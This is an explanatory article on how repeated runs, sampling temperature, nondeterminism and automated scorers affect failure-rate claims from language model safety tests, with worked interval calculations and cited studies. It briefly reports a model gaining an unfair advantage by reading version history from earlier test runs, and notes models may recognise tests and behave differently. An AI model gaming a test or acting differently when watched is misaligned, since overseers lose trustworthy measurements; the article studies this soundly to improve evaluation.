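# Repeated runs and scorer validation in language model safety tests

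## What does a safety claim based on test runs assert?

A safety test of a language model is a set of prompts or scenarios for checking whether the model behaves in ways that could cause harm, such as explaining how to make a poison or deceiving the person it works for. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent firms run their own. The public usually sees only a percentage or a one-sentence summary of it.

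Two problems make it harder to support a safety claim with test runs. First, a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, refusing one time and complying another. Testers account for this with repeated runs, in which they give the model each prompt many times. Second, a large test yields thousands of responses, so testers score them with a program, which makes mistakes. In scorer validation, people or other models judge a sample of the responses without knowing the program's verdicts, and the testers compare the two sets of verdicts.

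Suppose the claim "the model does not help people break into other people's email accounts" rests on the following test. A tester writes 50 requests for such help and gives each one to the model 20 times. A program marks 60 of the 1,000 responses, or 6%, as failures. Published claims can be just as short. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that its evaluations "show low rates of concerning behavior", including cooperation with misuse, and left the details to a longer document.

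Read literally, the claim about email accounts is false if even one of the 60 marks is right. A tester who wants to keep it has to restate it as a claim about a rate, and then has to settle which rate. It could mean any of these:

1. In the 1,000 runs that the tester made, the model rarely helped.
2. If the tester put the same 50 requests to the model again, under the same settings, it would rarely help.
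3. If the tester wrote other requests of the same kind, the model would rarely help with those.
4. When people use the model in the world, it rarely helps anyone break into an account.

### Four claims of different reach

The statement about the observed runs describes only the 1,000 responses already collected. It requires no statistical inference, and it can be wrong only if some of those responses were scored incorrectly. It is of little use because users will receive new responses.

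A statement about further runs of the same 50 requests is a prediction, and it assumes that each request has a stable probability of drawing a harmful response. These probabilities can differ greatly within one test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so it can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next.

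The step from those 50 requests to other requests of the same kind is larger, and test reports often don't discuss it. In its summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. In its analysis of 22 models on three public tests, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider universe, because an estimate for the wider universe also has to account for chance in which questions were included in the test.

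A claim about real-world use goes further still. It requires what evaluators call external validity, which means that results under test conditions carry over to real conditions. Real users may write in other languages, hide their purpose, or reach the model through a product with its own instructions. The model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats such cues as a threat to external validity and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

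Real users can also try again. Suppose every request had a 6% chance of getting help on each attempt, and the attempts were independent. Someone who tried ten times would get help at least once with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. "The model refuses 94% of the time" and "the model helps nearly half of the people who ask ten times" would both be true. Running the same test more times cannot determine which of the two matters for a release decision, because that depends on who the users are and what they do after a refusal.

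### The terms, with examples

Organisations use different words for the parts of a test. The International Network calls an item a "test item" and Anthropic calls it a "task", while both call a run a "trial". The table gives one term for each concept, with an example from the email test. The numbers for sensitivity and specificity are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One prompt or scenario that the tester puts to the model | "My ex changed her password. How do I get into her email?" |
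| Run | One execution of one item from a fresh start, which gives one response or transcript | The seventh time the tester sends that prompt, in a new conversation |
| Condition | A fixed combination of model, settings and instructions under which the tester runs the items | One model version, default settings, no added instructions |
| Failure | A response that shows the unsafe behaviour the test looks for | A response that explains how to reset the password behind the owner's back |
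| Failure rate | The probability that a run fails, for one item or on average over a stated population of items | An item with a failure rate of 10% fails in about 2 of 20 runs |
| Automated scorer | Any program that marks a response pass or fail | A rule that passes every response containing "I can't help with that" and fails the rest |
| Reference label | The verdict that testers treat as correct when they check a scorer, usually from human review | Two reviewers read a response and agree that it gives real help |
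| Sensitivity | The share of true failures that the scorer marks as failures | Of 40 true failures the scorer marks 36: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of true passes that the scorer marks as passes | Of 960 true passes the scorer marks 936 as passes: 97.5% |

An automated scorer can be as simple as the keyword rule in the table, or it can be a language model, called a judge model, that scores each response against written criteria.

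The definition of a run requires a fresh start, which matters most when the model works as an agent, using tools and changing files over many steps. Files left over from an earlier run can help or hinder a later one, and the runs are then no longer independent evidence. Anthropic observed this in some of its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs.

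Most arguments over results start with the definition of failure. A response might decline to help with the ex-partner's account and then describe in general terms how thieves trick people into giving up their passwords. The tester should decide before the runs begin whether that counts as help. Anthropic's usable standard for a good task is that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. A task that doesn't meet this standard adds noise to the failure rate, however often the tester runs it.

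### Why the same item gives different responses

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text it uses to compute the next scores. An early draw can therefore change the rest of the response. For example, a reply that opens with "Sure" tends to continue differently from one that opens with "Sorry".

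Temperature controls how even the draw is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that at T = 1 the model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, odds of 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, and "Sure" falls to about 1.2%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 instead takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, and "Sure" rises to 25%. At T = 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so it never opens with "Sure".

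Testers still need repeated runs at a temperature of 0 because the responses vary a little. The International Network attributes this variation to causes outside the sampling, such as the way a provider groups requests into batches. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), names batching as the main cause, because the size of the batches changes with the load on the servers. A different batch size can alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen.

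The stronger objection is that temperature 0 changes the quantity being measured. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. The average score at normal temperature is two thirds. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly where that chance is above one half and always answers incorrectly elsewhere, so the average rises to three quarters. In a safety test, the same rounding can hide the behavior the tester is looking for. If a single token determines whether the model helps, it will never help at temperature 0 on an item where it helps in 10% of ordinary runs. Miller advises testers not to change the temperature unless they want to study the model at the new setting, which seems right for any claim about ordinary use.

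Some models do not let testers choose sampling settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts them, and the main control left is "effort", which governs how much work the model puts into a response. Defaults for such settings change between versions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that a request that leaves effort unspecified runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and at medium effort on its successor. A tester who runs the same code on both models without specifying effort is therefore comparing them at different effort levels, and may attribute to the new version a change caused by the setting.

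### From 60 marks to a failure rate

If a scorer marks 6% of the responses as failures, the model's actual failure rate may differ from 6% because of chance in the runs, the choice of items, and errors in the marks.

Because the draws are random, the scorer might mark 52 or 71 runs as failures if the tester ran the same items another 1,000 times. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed from the data. The simplest formula treats the 1,000 runs as independent draws with one common failure rate and gives a range from 4.5% to 7.5%.

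The 95% means that if many testers repeated the exercise and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate, provided that every assumption behind the formula held. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 4.5% and 7.5%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that reading among the common errors. The true rate is either inside this particular interval or outside it, and assigning a probability to it requires further assumptions about which rates were plausible before the test. When two independent studies are equally precise, the 95% interval from one contains the estimate from the other only 83% of the time.

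Greenland and colleagues also call the interval a best-case measure of uncertainty, because it depends on a statistical model that may be wrong. A tester who tried several versions of the test and published the least alarming result would report an interval as narrow as an honest tester's.

The choice of items is the gap that the simple formula leaves out altogether. The total of 60 does not show how the marks fall across the 50 items. Every item might have a failure rate of 6%, so that each collects one or two marks. Or three items might fail in all 20 of their runs while the other 47 never fail, which also makes 60. Miller provides the notation for the difference. The score on item i is

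sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the item's own average (here its failure rate) and εᵢ is the chance part of a single run. Variation in x from item to item is between-item variance, and variation in ε is run-to-run variance. For single runs the two add up to the same total in both cases, 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. When every item fails at 6%, all of it is run-to-run variance. When three items always fail, all of it is between-item variance.

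The two cases support different claims. If three items always fail, another 1,000 runs of the same items would almost certainly produce 60 failures again. The tester would know much less about other requests of the same kind, because for them the test amounts to 50 observations, three of them failures. Several responses to one question are not independent draws from a wider population, so Miller rejects a margin of error computed from all the pooled runs when the claim concerns that population.

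His own method assumes that the items are drawn at random from a large, unseen population of possible items. Safety testers seldom choose items that way. If the tester in the example wrote all 50 requests in one afternoon, in English, with jealous ex-partners in mind, the 6% applies to something closer to "requests that this tester would think of" than to "requests for help with breaking into email accounts".

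Errors in the marks affect every version of the claim, including the bare record of the observed runs. With the sensitivity and specificity supposed in the table, 36 of the 60 marks are true failures and 24 are false alarms. The scorer missed 4 more failures, so the model failed in 40 runs, or 4%. If the scorer instead never raised a false alarm but caught only half of the true failures, the same 60 marks would come from 120 failures, a rate of 12%. Both rates lie outside the interval from 4.5% to 7.5%, and more runs with the same scorer would only narrow that interval around the wrong number. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. For the email test, that sample has to include some of the 940 responses that the scorer passed, since any failures it missed are among them.

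## How much do results change when the same test is run again?

A tester who repeats a whole test may get almost the same failure rate but different verdicts on many items, because new failures and new passes offset each other. The size of the change therefore depends on whether the tester reports the verdict on one item, a score over all items, or a comparison with a score from months earlier.

### The verdict on a single item

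In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Each seed starts a different set of random draws. A judge model sorted the 70,080 responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

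Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of verdict over their 20 runs. Some of this variation comes from the partial-answer category, since a hedged response can be scored as either a refusal or a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, the average share of requests with mixed verdicts fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. When they were counted as refusals, it fell to 11.4%. The least stable requests were mostly for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, so an unstable verdict doesn't always concern a dangerous request.

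Larsen then compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict of all 20 runs, and they matched 92.5% of the time. Those 20 runs mix four temperatures, but most testers use only one. The table shows how often the verdict from one run, or the majority verdict from three or five runs, matched the majority verdict of all five runs at the same temperature.

| Temperature | One run | Three runs | Five runs |
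|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 100% |

The last column must show full agreement because Larsen's "ground truth" is the majority of the same five runs. The first version of the paper gave 99.4% agreement for 20 runs out of 20. Larsen changed this to 100% in the latest version and added that it holds by construction.

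The same overlap inflates the other columns. If a model is equally likely to refuse or answer a request, two independent runs agree half the time. But one run picked from a set of five agrees with the majority of that set 69% of the time, because it is one of the five votes. The 90.3% at temperature 1 therefore overstates how well one run predicts the majority verdict of a fresh set.

A majority verdict is also an odd standard for safety. If the model helps with one of the 50 email requests in 10% of runs, the majority verdict for that request will almost certainly be "refused", and a single run will match it nine times out of ten, so both verdicts will usually hide the fact that the model sometimes helps.

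Larsen also calculated a more direct measure of the risk, the average number of attempts a user would need to get full compliance. Among the 454 of 3,504 request-model pairs in which the model complied fully at least once, the median was 2 attempts. In half of these pairs, then, the model complied in at least half of its runs, and a tester would find those failures with a handful of runs.

Unstable verdicts have much less effect on the failure rate over the whole test. The 7.5% of mismatches go in both directions, so they partly cancel out and change the rate by less than 7.5 points. If the runs of different requests are independent, the share of the 876 requests that Llama answers in a single pass would typically be within one percentage point of its long-run average.

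### Scores from one run to ten

Conversations can vary more than single replies, because each reply affects what the other side writes next. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *When No Benchmark Exists* using SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays a user and probes the tested model over several turns. A judge model then grades the severity of what happened, and the tool converts the grade to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The team ran eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. They tested Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse.

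The authors measured how far the score from fewer runs typically was from the score from all ten. For the unaltered models, the typical gap on a scenario was 8.3 points with one run and 0.9 points with nine. They concluded that ten runs are enough to determine a score to within about one point.

The fall from 8.3 to 0.9 follows from the method, because the smaller sets of runs come from the same ten. Suppose the ten runs have an average of m, and the tester leaves out one run with a score of x. The average of the other nine is (10m − x)/9, and its distance from m is

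(10m − x)/9 − m = (m − x)/9

When one of ten runs is omitted, the average of the other nine differs from the ten-run average by one ninth of the distance between the omitted run and the ten-run average. The typical gap for nine runs is therefore always one ninth of the typical gap for one run, which here is 0.92 points compared with 8.3. A far less stable model with a typical gap of 27 points for one run would have a gap of 3 points for nine.

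The error in a score is its distance from the average of a very large number of runs. If the runs are independent, this error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs averaged. A single run's gap of 8.3 points from the ten-run average corresponds to about 8.3/√0.9 ≈ 8.7 points from the long-run average, so the ten-run score on one scenario is uncertain by about 8.7/√10 ≈ 2.8 points. Averaging over eight scenarios reduces the uncertainty to about one point, if all eight vary by similar amounts. Ten runs may well be enough to detect the differences of 5 to 20 points that the authors are looking for, as long as the claim concerns only those scenarios.

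The altered models' scores stabilized after fewer runs, with a gap below 2 points from three runs onward. They were near the bottom of the scale, and when a model fails nearly every time, its score can't vary much.

Gautam and colleagues repeated the check with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which the auditor is an agent that uses tools. Petri rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for how concerning the tested model's behavior is. For the unaltered models, the gap from the ten-run average was 0.38 points with one run and 0.04 points with nine, again a ninth as large. Only the one-run gap is evidence about stability. It is small compared with the average difference of more than 3.5 points between the unaltered and altered versions of the 9-billion-parameter model. But the check does not isolate how much a tested model varies when it uses tools itself on a long task, where an early mistake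 can change every later step.

### Similar benchmark scores, different failure rates

Engineers sometimes stress a component repeatedly to find its weak points before customers do. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applied this idea to language models, using 90 items from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

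Broadwater tested the same items in two ways. The short test, which imitates common practice, used three runs per item at temperature 0 and scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1. The long test used 100 runs per item at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and counted failures. In the short test, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, so they looked about equally safe. In the 100 runs at temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability.

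If a test gives a failure rate near 2% with three runs per item and nearly 20% with 100, the extra runs alone cannot explain the difference, and the tester should look for something else that changed. Under the same conditions, an average over three runs has the same expected value as an average over 100. The extra runs only reduce the scatter around it.

Scoring explains part of the gap between the short and long tests. A response that avoids harmful detail but never explicitly refuses earns half a point in the short test and counts as a full failure in the long one. Such responses made up 14.1% of Gemma's output in the 100 runs. Applying the half-point rule to the long test gives Gemma 0.876 and GPT-OSS 0.924, still well below their short-test scores. With 270 responses per model in the short test, chance would rarely move a score by more than about 0.03, so some other difference between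 the tests probably accounts for the rest of the gap.

The comparison between the models also depends on the definition of failure. Broadwater's main definition includes gibberish and any response the judge could not classify. The judge classified all 72,620 responses it judged, but gibberish accounts for more than three quarters of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature 0.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
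|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and those without an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under every definition, so the ranking is more reliable than the ratio. Gibberish may annoy customers, but it does not help anyone break into an email account, so anyone making a safety claim should report it separately.

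Broadwater also found that, for every model, fewer items passed every run in the long test than in the short one. Some of that drop is inevitable, because an item with a 2% failure rate has a 94% chance of passing all of 3 runs (0.98³) but a 13% chance of passing all of 100 (0.98¹⁰⁰). Counts of items that never failed can therefore be compared between two tests only if both used the same number of runs.

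A higher temperature made Larsen's verdicts less stable, but it did not reliably make Broadwater's models less safe. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the failure rate hardly changed for three of the four models and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS. Gemma's failure rate depended more on the choice of items than on temperature. On a separate set that Broadwater used to calibrate the method, its rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1, both far below the 19.5% on the main set.

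### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Responses can differ between runs even at temperature 0, where the model makes no random draw and a new seed should have no effect. When Larsen compared the texts at this setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

Much of this variation comes from the changes in batch size described earlier, which alter the rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

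A language model computes its token scores from many sums, and the order of the additions can slightly change the results. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the programs that do this arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) set the order to suit the size of the input, which changes with the batch. The small differences carry through the layers of the model and from one token to the next, until one of them determines which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

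Without batching, rounding would often cause no differences between runs. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that individual GPU programs can return exactly the same numbers every time for an input of a given shape. A server is "batch-invariant" if a request gets the same output whatever other requests are in the batch.

Thinking Machines published GPU programs with this property, and developers of serving software have begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that use such programs and produce bit-identical outputs across repeated runs. Results also vary for reasons other than batching. Yuan and colleagues (2025), cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that the number and type of GPUs and the numerical precision change the outputs and accuracy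 of reasoning models, even when the model always takes the top token. Testers who call a hosted model do not control its GPU programs, batching, hardware or precision.

Exact repeatability would help an engineer reproduce a particular failure but not estimate a failure rate, because 20 runs with the same seed would then give 20 copies of one response. The tester would still need new seeds and a temperature above 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the token probabilities, so it may have some effect at those temperatures too, but the random draws make it hard to notice.

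Differences in wording between runs seldom change the verdict. At temperature 0, Llama's responses to more than a quarter of the requests varied between runs, but the verdict from a single run matched the five-run majority 98.7% of the time. Some changes in verdict come from the judge model rather than the tested model. For requests that had drawn five identical responses, Larsen checked whether the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1, had given all five the same verdict. It had given mixed verdicts on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. So at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen's verdict changed at temperature 0 reflect noise in the judge. Testers can easily measure this noise by scoring the same responses twice.

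### Noise and drift

Repeating a test within the same week shows how much chance affects the result. Repeating it six months later also reflects drift, which is any lasting change in the model, the software that serves it or the test itself. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) has data on both from tests of guardrails, the programs that screen requests and responses for harmful content. Some guardrails are small purpose-built classifiers, and others are general models, such as GPT-5.2, instructed to judge harm.

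The team ran most systems five times on 1,400 requests and 1,300 request-response pairs, at temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Accuracy barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of at most 0.74 percentage points.

Chat models are likely to vary more than this, because a guardrail usually returns a short verdict while a chat model writes a long answer, and because the team deliberately left borderline cases out of the data. The team ran its jailbreak tests, which disguise a harmful request to get it past the guardrail, only once, and warns that those results may be less stable. Other results can also vary while accuracy stays stable. GPT-OSS-20B gave no readable verdict on 260 to 299 of the 1,400 requests, depending on the repetition, and the accuracy figure leaves those requests out.

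Waibl and colleagues also had results for 22 systems from a single run about six months earlier. When checking requests, 17 of the 22 detected harmful content at a rate within two points of their earlier rate. Most of the larger differences came from changes the team made to the test. ThinkGuard, which the team ran on its own hardware, gained 9.0 points because the team had changed the code that reads its verdicts. ShieldGemma lost 6.5 points because the team now explicitly set its temperature to 0. Both differences are many times larger than those between repeated runs.

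The team attributes the remaining changes to the providers. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 7.8 points more of the harmful responses than before. It also flagged 20.3% of harmless requests, up from 16.0%, and the team thinks a vendor update is the most likely reason. On requests, GPT-5.2 scored 4.3 points lower than before and GPT-5-nano 3.0 points lower, and the team could not find out why. The recent repetitions put GPT-5.2's average detection rate within ±0.6 points, so noise is unlikely to explain its drop. The earlier run used different test settings, so those are harder to rule out as a cause. The team also cautions that the software behind a model can change while the model's name stays the same.

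To separate noise from drift in the email test, the tester would have to repeat all 1,000 runs several times on each occasion. Suppose five repetitions in March give between 54 and 67 marks, and five in September give between 85 and 98. Random variation between runs is then unlikely to explain the increase, but the scorer may have changed. The tester can check this by rescoring the stored March responses with the September scorer. If they again get about 60 marks per repetition, the responses have changed because of a change in the model or in the settings and software around it.

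## How many runs are needed to estimate or bound a failure rate?

Suppose a tester runs one item from the email test 20 times under one condition. The item is "My ex changed her password. How do I get into her email?" Two of the responses give real help, so the observed failure rate is 10%. The tester wants to know the item's true failure rate. Assume for now that the scorer makes no mistakes, so random variation between runs is the only source of error.

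### The binomial model

If every run fails with the same probability p, and no run affects another, the number of failures in n runs follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence of k failures and n − k passes, and the fraction in front is the number of such sequences. If the item's true failure rate is 10%, a test of 20 runs has a 12% chance of no failures, 27% of one, 29% of two, 19% of three and 13% of four or more. Equally careful testers could therefore report a failure rate anywhere from 0% to 20% for the same item.

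The observed rate typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error, which is 6.7 percentage points here. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many runs. To get a 95% interval of roughly ±m, the tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

runs. For an item that fails about 10% of the time, that means about 140 runs for ±5 points, 860 for ±2 points and 3,460 for ±1 point. The tester has to guess p beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot test.

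The model also requires independent runs. Correlated runs, such as those that share leftover files, carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

### Four ways to compute an interval

The normal interval is the simple formula that gave 4.5% to 7.5% for the 60 marks in 1,000 runs. With p̂ for the observed rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The normal-approximation confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. It uses the observed failure rate to calculate the uncertainty in that rate, so it is unreliable when the observed rate is a poor estimate of the true rate.

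The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but reverses the calculation. It contains every value of p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, where each standard error comes from that value of p and not from p̂. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. When k failures are observed, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have that probability.

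A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, k failures in n runs give a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution for the failure rate p. The middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but only if the prior is right.

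The table compares the methods for 20 runs. The last row uses the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the limits in that row.

| Method | 0 failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
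| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 3.0% to 30.4% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 11.7% | 0.5% to 21.1% | 2.1% to 28.4% |

If an item fails once or twice in 20 runs, the normal-approximation interval for its failure rate includes impossible negative values. If it never fails in those runs, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which wrongly implies that 20 runs are enough to prove the item can never fail.

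### Why the normal formula fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often each type of interval contains the true rate. They used simulated data because the true rate of a real model is unknown. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 datasets in total. They computed the intervals for every dataset and repeated the experiment five times.

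At 100 observations, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with smaller datasets they contained it less often. Coverage was also below 95% for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data. The Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% even in small datasets.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all rates from 0 to 1, and it can be larger for the rates near 0 that safety testers mostly deal with. Suppose an item's true failure rate is 2% and many testers run it 100 times each. About 13% of them see no failures, and the normal formula gives them an interval from 0% to 0%. Almost all the others get an interval that contains 2%, so the formula succeeds about 87% of the time.

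The normal interval doesn't become steadily more reliable as runs are added. For a true failure rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculated that the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 runs but 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which are about 15% of tests at these sizes. Their upper limit is 0.5006% with 591 runs, just above the true rate, and 0.4997% with 592, just below it.

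Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, and Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because it usually contains the true value more often than its stated confidence level. That advice suits a tester who wants a good estimate, but a safety claim depends on the upper limit, and a limit that is too low makes the model look safer than it is.

The Jeffreys limit of 11.7% after 20 clean runs can be too low. An item with a 12% failure rate passes 20 runs in a row 7.8% of the time, about three times the 2.5% that the upper limit of a 95% interval should allow. Brown and colleagues noticed this problem near zero and substituted the Clopper–Pearson limit there. Wilson intervals also have poor coverage near zero, but mostly because their lower limit is too high after a single failure, which overstates the risk. For an upper bound on a failure rate, Clopper–Pearson's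 guaranteed coverage seems worth the extra width.

### When no run fails

A tester who sees no failures usually wants only an upper bound. If the failure rate is p, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 runs produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson limit in the table above is 16.8% because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error in each direction, while a one-sided bound puts the full 5% on the upper limit.

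For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications in more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels, with 0.01 replacing 0.05 for 99% confidence.

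| Runs, all passed | 95% bound | Shortcut 3/n | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 37% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 21% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.15% |

A single failure raises the bound sharply. After 59 clean runs it is 5%, and if the 60th run fails, it jumps to 7.7%.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, uses four attack runs for each combination of a task, a model and the software that connects the model to its tools. It cautions that zero or four successful attacks out of four do not establish that an agent is always safe or always unsafe. By the formula, the failure rate could be as high as 53% if no attacks succeed, or as low as 47% if all four do.

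The bound applies only to what the tester sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models and repairs the models until they conform to a standard. All 604 test cases ended without errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The paper limits that figure to cases from the same mixture of four model backends and does not extend it to arbitrary inputs. Similarly, 604 runs of one email request without a failure would bound the failure rate only for that request.

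The true failure rate may be much lower than its upper bound, so the bound shouldn't be read as an estimate. Drug regulators use the 3/n rule for side effects that did not occur in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance also uses it to assign a frequency to side effects that first appear after a drug is on the market, which can make them look more common than they are. Similarly, "up to 26%" after ten clean runs reflects how little the tester knows, and the item may never fail.

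Bayesian methods can replace the bound with a full distribution, but when no failures occur, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 20 clean runs, the upper limit is 16.1% with the uniform prior and 11.7% with the Jeffreys prior, although statisticians describe both priors as noninformative. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such conflicts are a reason to use a prior based on real information. This works well when the tester has relevant earlier results, such as those from a nearly identical model. When the developer chooses the prior for its own product, outsiders have good reason to prefer the bound.

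### Comparing two conditions

Testers often want to know whether a new version of a model fails more often than the old one, or whether a safety instruction helps. With n runs in each condition, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the conditions are in fact the same, this happens about 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the test reports a difference that really exists. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. Solving for n gives

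n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

To tell 10% from 5%, the tester needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475)/0.05², or about 430 runs in each condition.

| True failure rates | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 |
| 10% and 1% | 97 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 903 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 |

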